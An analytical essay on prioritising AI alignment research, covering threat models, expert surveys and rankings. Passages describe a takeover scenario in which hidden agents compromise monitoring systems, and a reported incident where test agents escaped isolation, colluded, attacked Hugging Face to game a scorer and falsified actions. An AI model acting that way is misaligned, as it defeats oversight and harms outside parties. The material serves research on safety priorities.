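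### How long a comparison lasts

Timing affects the value of a mission as well as its cost. Launch windows, for example, influenced the 2011 survey's choice between Uranus and Neptune. An alignment result may also have a deadline, because a method for training a system safely is worth much less once the company has released that system.

A ranking needs to stay useful long enough for funders to act on it. Astronomers' broad questions change slowly enough for that, but the National Academies found that detailed questions can change faster, and discoveries sometimes upset the plans. Evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating appeared during the 2000 astronomy survey, and cosmology's priorities changed before the next one. This was an exception, though, and astronomers had ten years to adjust to it.

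Alignment priorities changed faster between 2025 and 2026. The two Singapore meetings were 13 months apart, and the *2026 Singapore Consensus* came with a separate report on managing AI agents because companies had begun to deploy them so widely. It also called for ways to verify oversight that developers have handed over to AI systems. New models had abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent, which made research on cyber defence more urgent. Three of the four research areas carried over from 2025, so the broad aims changed much less than the work within them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to rapid technological change.

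The shifts towards practical safety work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and Lindsey describe happened within about two years. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* listed "pragmatic interpretability" as a separate agenda, with only three publications, compared with 44 for sparse coding. Ranking agendas by their activity in 2025 would have put an approach that two leading teams now favour near the bottom.

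The technical case for an agenda can change as well. Many researchers had turned to learned features, such as those produced by sparse coding, because a model's individual neurons seemed too complicated to study directly. In November 2026, however, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. A committee that had ranked the two approaches would want to revisit its ranking, although the result does not show that work on learned features was a mistake.

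Automation also changes the cost of research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with ideal training. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in seven days. AI agents then closed 97 per cent in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At $100 an hour, 800 hours of a human researcher's time would cost $80,000, excluding computing. The $18,000 doesn't include pay for the people who set up the experiment, and an hour of an agent's work may not be equivalent to an hour of a person's.

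These savings are uneven. Anthropic judged that automated research was already practical where a computer can grade the outcome, and that the main bottleneck was moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Chen and colleagues needed only one graphics processor for each attempt to correct a model's behaviour. Projects of this kind may become several times cheaper while theoretical work costs as much as before. This would change how the two kinds of work rank on value for money, even if nobody changed their mind about what the results were worth. An independent cost evaluation could miss this change because it relies on records of past projects.

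If an alignment survey took two years, as a decadal survey does, projects of the kind Lindsey's team now favours might finish before it appeared. An alignment committee would have to work much faster, perhaps revising its advice every year, or advise only on things that last longer, such as facilities and funding lines. Even a facility could become outdated quickly if its designers built it around one kind of model or one way of looking inside models.

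## How far do researchers disagree about the threat, and does it change what they would fund?

Two alignment researchers can agree on what a project will cost and produce but disagree about whether to fund it, because they expect different disasters. A lie detector looks essential to someone who fears that AI systems will deceive their developers, but much less useful to someone who fears that honest, obedient systems will leave people with no influence over their own economy.

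### Four threat models

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described a takeover that starts inside an AI company. AI agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and compromise the systems that should detect it. The unaware company keeps training more capable models, which the hidden agents recruit. As staff hand over more work to AI, the agents gain control of the company and of how it builds later models. Governments and armies come to depend on those models too, and the agents can then seize power by force. Cotra thought the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up the hidden operation within six months.

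*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which Andrew Critch wrote around 2020, describes a threat in which companies learn to build powerful AI that does what its users want, and commercial and political pressure leads them to sell it widely. These systems then deal with one another faster than people can follow, and people gradually lose the ability to understand the world economy and ensure that it keeps them happy and alive. Machines that cooperate better with each other than with people could eventually replace humans, even if every machine had obeyed its user and deceived no one.

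Other researchers worry most about what people will do with AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* covers catastrophes caused by human decisions rather than by autonomous systems. It singles out biological weapons and cyberattacks as near-term concerns, because AI helps more people acquire the means to attack. In another scenario, a small group uses obedient AI to take over a country and make its rule permanent.

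The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. They expect it to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulators before a new capability has much effect. They still expect harm, and in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adapt, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. They recommend building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. For example, governments could improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would help against biological attacks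 whether or not the attackers had used AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes much of this. Two of its objections bear directly on research priorities. It argues that nobody can label a category of risks "speculative" and then neglect it, and that controlling AI systems is not enough unless they are also aligned.

People can take several of these dangers seriously at once. They disagree mostly about how likely each one is, and some have tried to measure this disagreement with surveys.

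### What the surveys can show

An online survey in August 2020 is the most direct evidence, although it is now old. Its organisers wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, mostly at leading organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. They then estimated the probability of each of these scenarios:

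- a single hostile superintelligence takes over
- many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, together push people out of power
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence
- AI makes a war between people catastrophic
- someone deliberately misuses AI

The median estimate for each was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and "other scenarios" got 20 per cent. But individual estimates varied widely. A quarter of respondents gave the superintelligence scenario 5 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. For every scenario, at least one person's estimate was 70 per cent or higher. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

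Since entering the field, 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario. The organisers suggested that some of them might have come to expect another kind of catastrophe first.

This sample is closer than the later ones to the group who would rank alignment research, but it mixes technical researchers with governance specialists. The estimates also don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could have given the same answers as someone who put it at 50 per cent.

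Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader group. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Their beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off a system that behaved badly. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

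The two viewpoints are tendencies more than separate camps. Field identified them from correlations between answers, some as weak as 0.25. In addition, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both.

Field's survey is weak evidence about alignment researchers. Safety researchers made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, and most came from one fellowship in Cambridge. Their average answers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests only about seven people answered those questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. This large gap between safety researchers and other respondents doesn't show how far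 alignment researchers disagree with one another.

A newer survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (February 2026), drew 59 responses from people attending a private summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25 per cent, and individual estimates ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Respondents also rated whether people working on these risks should put more or less effort into each one, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average rating for people using AI to seize power was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14.

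These leaders were asked about the next unit of effort, so their answers don't show that they think misaligned AI is a minor danger. Someone could think it the greatest danger of all and still believe that it already gets its fair share of effort. Several respondents said they had favoured neglected topics. Critics pointed out that the summit drew heavily on one part of the community, and that the organisers had recommended reading that argued for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read it.

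The answers on misaligned AI also depended on when respondents expected artificial general intelligence, which the organisers defined as AI able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Respondents who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned strongly towards less. So researchers who agree on what might go wrong can still disagree about priorities because they expect artificial general intelligence at different times.

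Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of AI researchers were most worried about an existential threat, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use and 7 per cent for jobs. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5 per cent for each of 24 risks, even with practical measures to reduce it. The two results are compatible, because people can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about something else. Neither sample represents alignment researchers, who chose their work partly because of their views on risk.

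### How a threat model orders research

In his post, Critch used a threat model to rate ten existing research areas by how helpful further work in each would be for preventing risks comparable to human extinction. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

| Research area | Score out of 10 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | Institutions that can inspect one another's AI can cooperate more easily |
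| Accountability | 8 | Holding AI systems to account helps hold their makers to account |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | Society will move too fast for people to govern it unaided |
| Fairness | 6 | It shows that companies can meet public demands |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | It makes researchers think about real people |
| Reducing side effects | 4 | Most work concerns accidents, not harm to outsiders |
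| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | Some applications would help, but others would do harm |
| Training many agents together | 2 | Companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of machines |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | Companies already want it for products and advertising |
| Robustness in new conditions | 1 | Companies already need it to sell AI |

Many alignment researchers would be surprised to see preference learning at the bottom, since it includes training models on people's judgements of their answers. Critch agreed that it helps with alignment, but he thought that progress in alignment would bring powerful systems to market sooner and leave governments less time to negotiate treaties about them. Making each machine more obedient also doesn't remove the main danger if that danger is a society of obedient machines that nobody can govern.

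An alignment researcher who summarised the post for a newsletter accepted much of its reasoning but not its ranking. This reviewer thought Critch worried too little about systems that pursue the wrong aims and too much about governance. The reviewer put the chance of an existentially bad failure from wrong aims at 10 per cent without extra work by people concerned about the long-term future, and thought it was that low mainly because companies have strong incentives to prevent it. Critch may have agreed about those incentives. But the reviewer was much more optimistic than Critch that existing institutions would cope with well-behaved AI, which leaves less danger on the governance side and moves research on AI's aims up the list.

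Another commenter traced most of the post's unusual views to unusual estimates of how large the various risks were. But the commenter and Critch also disagreed about how companies decide when to launch a product. Say a company's AI scores 40 for reliability and 40 for speed, and both scores rise by 10 points a year. If the company launches when reliability reaches 60, it will launch in two years. Research that immediately adds 10 points of reliability brings the launch forward by a year, and the product is no more reliable than it would have been. Critch thought this was roughly how companies decide. The commenter thought it more plausible that they weigh several qualities together. If the company launches when the two scores add up to 120, the same research brings the launch forward by only six months, and the product has a reliability of 65 instead of 60.

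To understand why its members rank projects differently, a committee would need to ask them both which disaster they fear and how they expect each project to change what companies do. The second question may be easier to investigate, since researchers can study how companies decided on past launches.

### Which disagreements reverse the order?

Disagreements about the total risk may not affect a ranking at all, though they get the most attention. In the invented example below, Ana thinks there is an 8 per cent chance of an AI takeover and a 2 per cent chance that people gradually lose their influence. Ben puts these at 2 per cent and 8 per cent. Chi's estimates are half of Ana's, at 4 per cent and 1 per cent. All three agree that a lie detector would remove a tenth of the takeover risk, that accountability tools would remove a tenth of the risk of gradual loss, and that better auditing would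 remove a twentieth of both. The projects cost the same.

| Reduction in risk, in percentage points | Ana | Ben | Chi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Better auditing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Accountability tools | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Ana thinks the total danger is twice as great as Chi does, but they rank the projects identically. Chi might give less money to alignment and more to, say, preventing pandemics, which matters to a funder who supports both. Ana and Ben agree on the total danger but rank the projects in opposite orders. The spread from 5 to 95 per cent among the leaders surveyed in 2026 is therefore less of a problem for a ranking than it looks. The spread in the 2020 survey matters more, because it concerns the relative likelihood of the scenarios. If two respondents agreed on the total risk, but one was at the upper quartile for the superintelligence scenario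 and the other at the lower quartile, the first would value a project that addressed only that scenario four times as highly as the second.

A fourfold difference doesn't have to change the order. If the lie detector would remove half of the takeover risk, Ben would value it at 1 point and also put it first. Disagreement about the threat can reorder projects of similar quality and still leave an outstanding one at the top of everyone's list.

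Some disagreements are more serious than a reversed ranking, because one researcher thinks a project is harmful. Someone who fears biological attacks may want to make open-weight models impossible to retrain for dangerous purposes, while someone who fears that a few companies or governments will monopolise AI may want anyone to be able to modify a powerful model. Research on locking models against modification would serve the first aim and could damage the second. The training method that makes agents more obedient to their operators raises the same problem. A low rank would not express this objection, since a funder with enough money might still pay for low-ranked projects.

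### Work that several threat models favour

In the example, better auditing comes second for all three. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives real examples, listing transparency, auditing and legal protection for outside safety researchers as measures that people support whether or not they think AI is a normal technology. Someone who fears a takeover wants auditors to catch systems that hide their aims, while someone who fears misuse wants them to test whether a company's safeguards work.

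Security is another candidate. A hospital that repairs the flaws in its software is harder to attack, both for criminals using AI and for an AI system acting on its own. One of the leaders surveyed in 2026 named information, biological and nuclear security as the way to avoid takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor want security testing with AI tools for schools, power grids and small businesses that can't afford to defend themselves. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of their essay, describes one category of their proposals as measures that help whatever course AI takes.

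People with very different fears support interpretability, but perhaps for different projects. Critch valued it mainly because companies and governments could use it to check one another's systems, which requires results that an outsider can understand. But a company looking for signs of deception in its own models could use a method that only its specialists understand. Critch also warned that he might lose enthusiasm for the area if it came to serve mainly commercial or military ends.

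Much of the work that researchers agree on is also outside alignment research. Legal protection for researchers is a policy, and repairing a hospital's software is ordinary security work. The leaders surveyed in 2026 could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, and they most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14. A ranking limited to technical alignment work would leave out some of the projects that people with different threat models most easily agree on. It could still include the research behind those projects, such as methods for auditing a model without access to its developer's secrets.

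### Is evidence narrowing the gap?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit known software flaws when a large number of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and, with help from AI tools, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the best account of what the agents did.

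OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7 per cent of the records contained falsified actions, all in what looked like small trials. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' deception was aimed at the scorer, not at people.

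The incident is evidence for the takeover threat model because it involved concealment, cooperation and the pursuit of a goal that nobody intended, all of which are part of the model. It is weaker evidence for the later steps, since the agents were trying to get a better test score and the investigators did not find them planning to keep power over OpenAI. Cotra, who had been wrong about the incident's scale, the agents' motives and their efforts to alter records, concluded that it felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full takeover. The figure is an impression of how far behaviour has moved, not the probability of a takeover.

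Others drew different lessons, some of them before the investigators had published. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she calls talk of the models' autonomy or intent a convenient way for OpenAI to avoid responsibility. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses sociologists' term for failures we should expect in complex, tightly connected systems. But Marcus, though a well-known critic of today's language models, wrote in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that people were not wrong to be concerned. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that he expected people to look back on the incident as an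 inflection point in AI safety.

People who take the risk of takeover seriously disagreed too. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control, rejecting the claim that the attack proved alignment training doesn't work. He suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any such training. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, found it hard to see why the attack had changed anyone's mind, since the theory of AI risk had predicted it. He also rejected the economist Tyler Cowen's more reassured reading. He thought we can learn little about later incidents from limited damage in the first, just as we can learn little about the centre of a hurricane from light rain at its edge.

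These readings differ mostly about causes, which the investigation could not settle. Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the investigators had no access to the main model involved. Researchers could learn more by giving the same impossible tasks to versions of a model with and without alignment training, inside a properly isolated system. If both versions cheated equally often, Shlegeris's explanation would look weaker. If neither version could get out of the system, that would support Khlaaf's claim that ordinary engineering was enough, at least for models of that ability.

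The disagreement about causes has only a limited effect on what to fund next. Khlaaf's reading supports better isolation and standard safety engineering, while Cotra's supports ways to find hidden agents and to protect the systems that monitor them. These priorities overlap, and a committee could rank both highly without deciding whether the agents had anything like intent. The two readings diverge on longer-term work, such as training systems not to want to escape, which looks much less urgent if good engineering can contain the systems.

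Nobody has yet measured whether the attack changed researchers' priorities, since the survey of AI safety leaders took place five months before it. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays up to August 2026, includes none about the attack. The attack may also have done little to settle the choice between takeover and gradual loss of influence. Critch had warned that fleets of machines might learn to cooperate in ways that excluded people, and more than a thousand agents did so in July. Someone with Ana's initial views and someone with Ben's could both have become more worried without reordering their lists.

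## What happened when experts did rank AI safety research?

Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate areas of technical AI safety research. In May 2025 they published what they describe as the first ranking to cover the whole field. Surveys about how AI might cause a disaster, by contrast, leave funders to infer which research would help.

### How the survey worked

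The organisers, led from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divided AI reliability and security research into 20 categories and 105 areas, leaving out policy research. They started from a recent review of the safety of language models, and about 15 experts suggested changes.

They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written a leading paper in one of the areas, and 53 took part. Each respondent picked one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, skipping any they didn't know well. About half of those who described their background were academics, and only one worked for a government.

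For each area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million in extra, targeted funding over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

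The promise score is the mean importance multiplied by the mean tractability, so it can run from 1 to 25. These areas came top:

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
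| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for the ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. Mathematical theories of why deep learning works ranked at the bottom. Some security work scored very high on importance but low on tractability. For example, controlling access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, got 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, which put it 44th.

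O'Brien and colleagues wanted to help funders find the research that reduces risk most per extra dollar, but the promise score does not measure that. Suppose one area would halve the risk of severe harm and another would cut it by a tenth. A respondent who considers both reductions significant would strongly agree with both statements and give each area a 5. Research that would prevent human extinction and research that would prevent a disaster with 150 victims can also both score 5, because both outcomes meet the threshold for severe harm. The definition of tractability requires "measurable" progress within two years, which favours work whose success is easy to demonstrate.

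### The 29 areas without a rank

The organisers dropped any area with fewer than three ratings on either question. This removed 29 of the 105:

| Category | Areas dropped |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 6 of 6 |
| Ethics | 5 of 5 |
| Privacy | 5 of 5 |
| Accountability | 4 of 4 |
| Safety of systems other than language models | 4 of 4 |
| In-context learning, reasoning and scaling | 4 of 7 |
| Tests for specific dangers | 1 of 4 |

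These areas received too few scores, rather than low ones, even though the organisers spread their invitations fairly evenly and wrote to 45 more people in February 2025 to fill gaps. Machine learning specialists dominated the sample, and O'Brien and colleagues think this may have skewed the answers towards topics popular in that field.

The gaps in the ranking matter for the disagreements about threat models. The ranking omits accountability and fairness, which Critch rated highly. The accountability areas included auditing mechanisms, which people with very different fears tend to support, and methods to prevent AI from concentrating power. A year later, most of the AI safety leaders surveyed wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. The ranking also omits a test for a specific danger, which measures how well AI can automate AI research.

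### How firm is the order?

The average area had about five ratings. Six of the top ten had only three or four ratings for importance, whereas health researchers found that rankings stabilize at about 40.

Forecasting new abilities came first because all three people who rated its importance gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, its mean importance rating would have been 4.33 and its promise score 4.33 × 4.25 = 18.4, which is sixth place. If one of them had skipped the question, the area would have had only two ratings and been left out of the ranking. Weapons testing, which came second, would have dropped to fifth if one of its three importance ratings had been one point lower.

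Scores based on more ratings are steadier, but still imprecise. The best-covered area was the detection of latent abilities, which a model has but doesn't show in ordinary tests. Sixteen people rated it, they agreed closely, and it came sixth with a promise score of 18.59. The published variances imply a standard error of about 0.82 if errors in the two means are independent, so a 95 per cent interval runs from about 17.0 to 20.2. That range includes every score from third place to sixteenth. It also assumes that the 16 were a random sample of experts, which they were not.

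The method of combining the answers also affects the order. Multiplying two ratings makes sense only if zero means none of the quality, and a scale that starts at 1 has no zero. If the organisers had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, a mean of "strongly disagree" on either question would have reduced an area's score to zero, and a low mean on one question would have lowered the score more. Access control would have scored 3.75 × 1.75 = 6.56 and dropped from 44th to 48th. The top ten would have stayed in the same order, because all ten have high means on both questions.

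The contrast between the top and bottom of the ranking is much more reliable than the exact ranks. The study of loss landscapes, which describes how a model's error changes as training adjusts its weights, came last of the 76 ranked areas with a score of 4.67. Only three people rated it, but it would still have come 64th if each had given it one more point on both questions. A funder could reasonably conclude that these respondents preferred testing for dangerous abilities to deep learning theory, but couldn't use the data to choose between the second area and the seventh.

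### What an average can hide

Feature and circuit analysis is a branch of interpretability in which researchers look for the parts of a model that represent particular concepts and carry out particular computations. Its mean importance rating was 3.43, which looks lukewarm, between neutral and mild agreement.

O'Brien and colleagues did not publish individual answers for this area, but we can reconstruct them almost completely. Seven people rated its importance, so a mean of 3.43 implies ratings that add up to 24. The published variance of 2.95 implies that their squares add up to 100. Only two sets of seven whole numbers from 1 to 5 fit:

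- 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1
- 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1

Nobody gave the neutral 3. Either four people thought the work important and three did not, or the split was five to two.

Overall, the experts disagreed most about designing AI systems that people can formally verify, meaning prove to be safe. All 12 who rated this category had selected it as one they knew. Its mean importance was 3.92, but the same calculation shows that at least seven raters gave it 5, three or four gave it 1 or 2, and again nobody gave it 3. They also disagreed about tractability, or whether $10 million would achieve a great deal or almost nothing. Only one set of answers fits: five people chose 5, one chose 4, two chose 3, one chose 2 and three chose 1.

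By contrast, the 16 people who rated the detection of latent abilities gave it seven 5s, eight 4s and one 3 for importance, and all of them gave it 4 or 5 for tractability. The other areas with the least disagreement were evaluation methods, agent monitoring, the security of multi-agent systems, and checks on whether interpretability methods work. O'Brien and colleagues observe that such areas have well-defined objectives and clear ways to put the results into practice. Evaluation methods ranked 14th, and the other four areas ranked 4th, 6th, 8th and 13th.

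Some of this link between agreement and high rank is arithmetic. When a mean is close to 5, most people must have given 5 or 4, so the scores can't vary much. The largest possible variance for a large group with mean *m* is (5 − *m*)(*m* − 1), which is 4 when the mean is 3 but only about 1.2 when it is 4.67. But this limit can't explain the agreement about latent abilities, which had a variance of 0.38 when its mean of 4.38 would have allowed a variance above 2.

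Most of the sharpest disagreements were about how to build safe or secure systems. Besides verifiable designs and circuit analysis, experts were sharply divided on data centre security, tamper-proofing, and ways to limit a model's ability to perform harmful tasks. They agreed more easily on whether to look for a danger than on how to remove it. A ranking by average score will therefore tend to put tests above remedies, even if some of the disputed remedies would do far more good if they worked.

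### Who rated which area

Respondents rated areas they had chosen as their own expertise. This has an advantage, since a specialist in data centres may know nothing about deception tests. But it also means that different people judged different areas, so differences in the ratings may partly reflect who gave them.

O'Brien and colleagues recognised that people might favour their own work. They hoped that if everyone rated only familiar areas, the bias would be roughly equal everywhere and would not affect the order, but the answers raise doubts about that. The three people who rated deep learning theory gave its areas between 2.00 and 2.67 for importance, while the six or seven who rated systems of many interacting agents gave those areas between 4.33 and 4.57. Perhaps multi-agent research really is that much more important, or perhaps the people who do it are more enthusiastic about their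 field, while theorists don't expect their own work to prevent disasters and say so.

The organisers could have separated the two explanations better by having everyone rate a few of the same areas. If one group rated those areas higher than another did, the organisers could have adjusted for it. They could also have made this adjustment using respondents who rated more than one category. Some must have, since the average person rated about ten areas and each category had three to seven. But with 53 respondents and 20 categories, few people would have rated both categories in any particular pair.

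Small groups of raters also make some patterns look stronger than they are. Five multi-agent areas reached the top 20, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that concern about such systems was growing. But roughly the same six or seven people presumably rated all five areas, so their answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. A single survey also can't show that concern is growing.

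The questionnaire also had no question about threat models, meaning which harm respondents had in mind and how likely they thought it was. It covered their expertise, job, employer and experience, and invited comments on each area. Without that information about threat models, nobody can tell why raters disagreed about circuit analysis. The sceptics may have thought the method would never work on large models, in which case better experiments could change their minds. Or they may have feared a disaster that the method would do nothing to prevent, such as deliberate misuse, in which case those experiments would be irrelevant.

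### The case for ranking anyway

O'Brien and colleagues admit most of these weaknesses. They call the results directional and ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. They acknowledge that their definitions put long-term and expensive work at a disadvantage. They also note that new problems had already appeared by the time they published, such as those raised by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Respondents suggested 16 research directions missing from the list of 105.

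They argue for publishing a ranking because funders have to choose with or without one. Without a ranking, funders may favour the most visible laboratories or whichever approaches dominate, and overlook less publicised work that would do more good. They were also somewhat encouraged that 52 of the 53 survey respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. But many respondents were rating fields they had chosen to work in, which weakens this as evidence of opportunity.

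It is fair to compare the ranking with having none, and the survey did give less fashionable subjects a chance to score well. But a funder could get much of the benefit by sorting areas into broad groups, such as those nearly all raters supported, those raters disagreed about, important ones that need more than $10 million, and those nobody had assessed properly. The published data already support that grouping, and it would hide less than a ranking from 1 to 76.

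Even some of the organisers' advice goes beyond what their ranking supports. For the first two years, they recommend independent tests of dangerous abilities, tools for scalable oversight and test environments for multi-agent systems, and describe all three as having high promise and strong consensus. Yet the highest-ranked area in their scalable oversight category, debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, came only 32nd. They may have meant the monitoring of agents, which came fourth, but a funder who took the recommendation literally would be backing work that respondents had rated much lower. The organisers also say that testing for dangerous abilities gets too little money for its importance, but they didn't ask respondents how much money any area was getting. Five respondents did write that a lack of funding for talented people was the main obstacle.

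Later events partly support the top of the ranking. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, several developers now report that their tests can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and some report the same for cyberattacks. The consensus calls for harder tests of cyber abilities and more studies of how much AI would help an attacker. In early 2025, specialists had ranked both kinds of testing in the top five.

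Their estimates of tractability may have held up less well. The third-ranked area, testing for deception and situational awareness, scored 4.25 for tractability. A year or so later, this research had become more necessary but also more difficult. Apollo Research tested a Claude 4.6 model that often remarked that it was being tested, and concluded that the tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

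### A ranking of security projects

The closest thing to a successor appeared in July 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues) ranked 68 projects for the research institute RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Most of the projects concern theft, sabotage and cyberattacks, and some are policies. But several overlap with alignment research, including limits on what AI agents may do, proofs that a system cannot copy itself elsewhere, and studies of how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on.

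Fourteen experts attended a workshop, rated each project's importance from 1 to 5 and then discussed their reasons. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted the substantial efforts already under way. Gekker and colleagues combined the three:

cost-effectiveness = mean importance ÷ (mean effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last part of the formula divides the credit equally among all efforts on the problem. If three efforts exist, a new one gets a quarter of the value. This accounts for how many efforts already exist, which O'Brien and colleagues left out. But it counts a large programme the same as a modest one, and the researchers could not count work that companies or governments keep secret.

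Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues replaced the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. They chose these values to match the wording of the guide that raters had used. Such a scale makes sense if a few projects matter far more than the rest. The step from 4 to 5 would count the same as any other in an ordinary average, but here it is worth 90 points, so a project's rank depends mostly on the share of its raters who gave it a 5.

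The first and fourth places show the effect. First place went to a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI, and fourth went to confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs. We can again work out the experts' answers from the published means and deviations.

| Rating | Deterrence strategy | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
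| 5 | 4 people | 4 people |
| 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean on the 1–5 scale | 4.00 | 4.36 |
| Mean on the new scale | 46.9 | 42.7 |

Everyone who rated confidential computing gave it at least 4, and it has a higher ordinary average than the deterrence strategy. The strategy ranks higher on the new scale because four of its nine raters gave it a 5, compared with four of 11 for confidential computing. If a tenth person had given the strategy a 3, it would have dropped from first to fourth. Gekker and colleagues warn that their scale may amplify extreme ratings and publish the deviations on both scales.

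The choice between importance and cost-effectiveness makes an even bigger difference. Only two of the 68 projects made the top ten on both measures: a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, and methods for auditing AI companies and their systems. The most cost-effective project was an online collection of security guides and training materials. It scored 8.75 for importance, about a fifth of confidential computing's score, but 2.29 for cost-effectiveness, compared with confidential computing's 0.02. A funder with a small budget and a government planning a ten-year programme could use the same study to justify very different choices.

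Commercial interests are another concern. Irregular, whose staff helped design the study, sells the services that came second and third in the full cost-effectiveness calculation: auditing methods and specifications for testing by simulated attackers. However, the invited experts gave the scores, and RAND told independent reviewers about the conflict and had them check for bias. Gekker and colleagues disclose all this at the start of their report.

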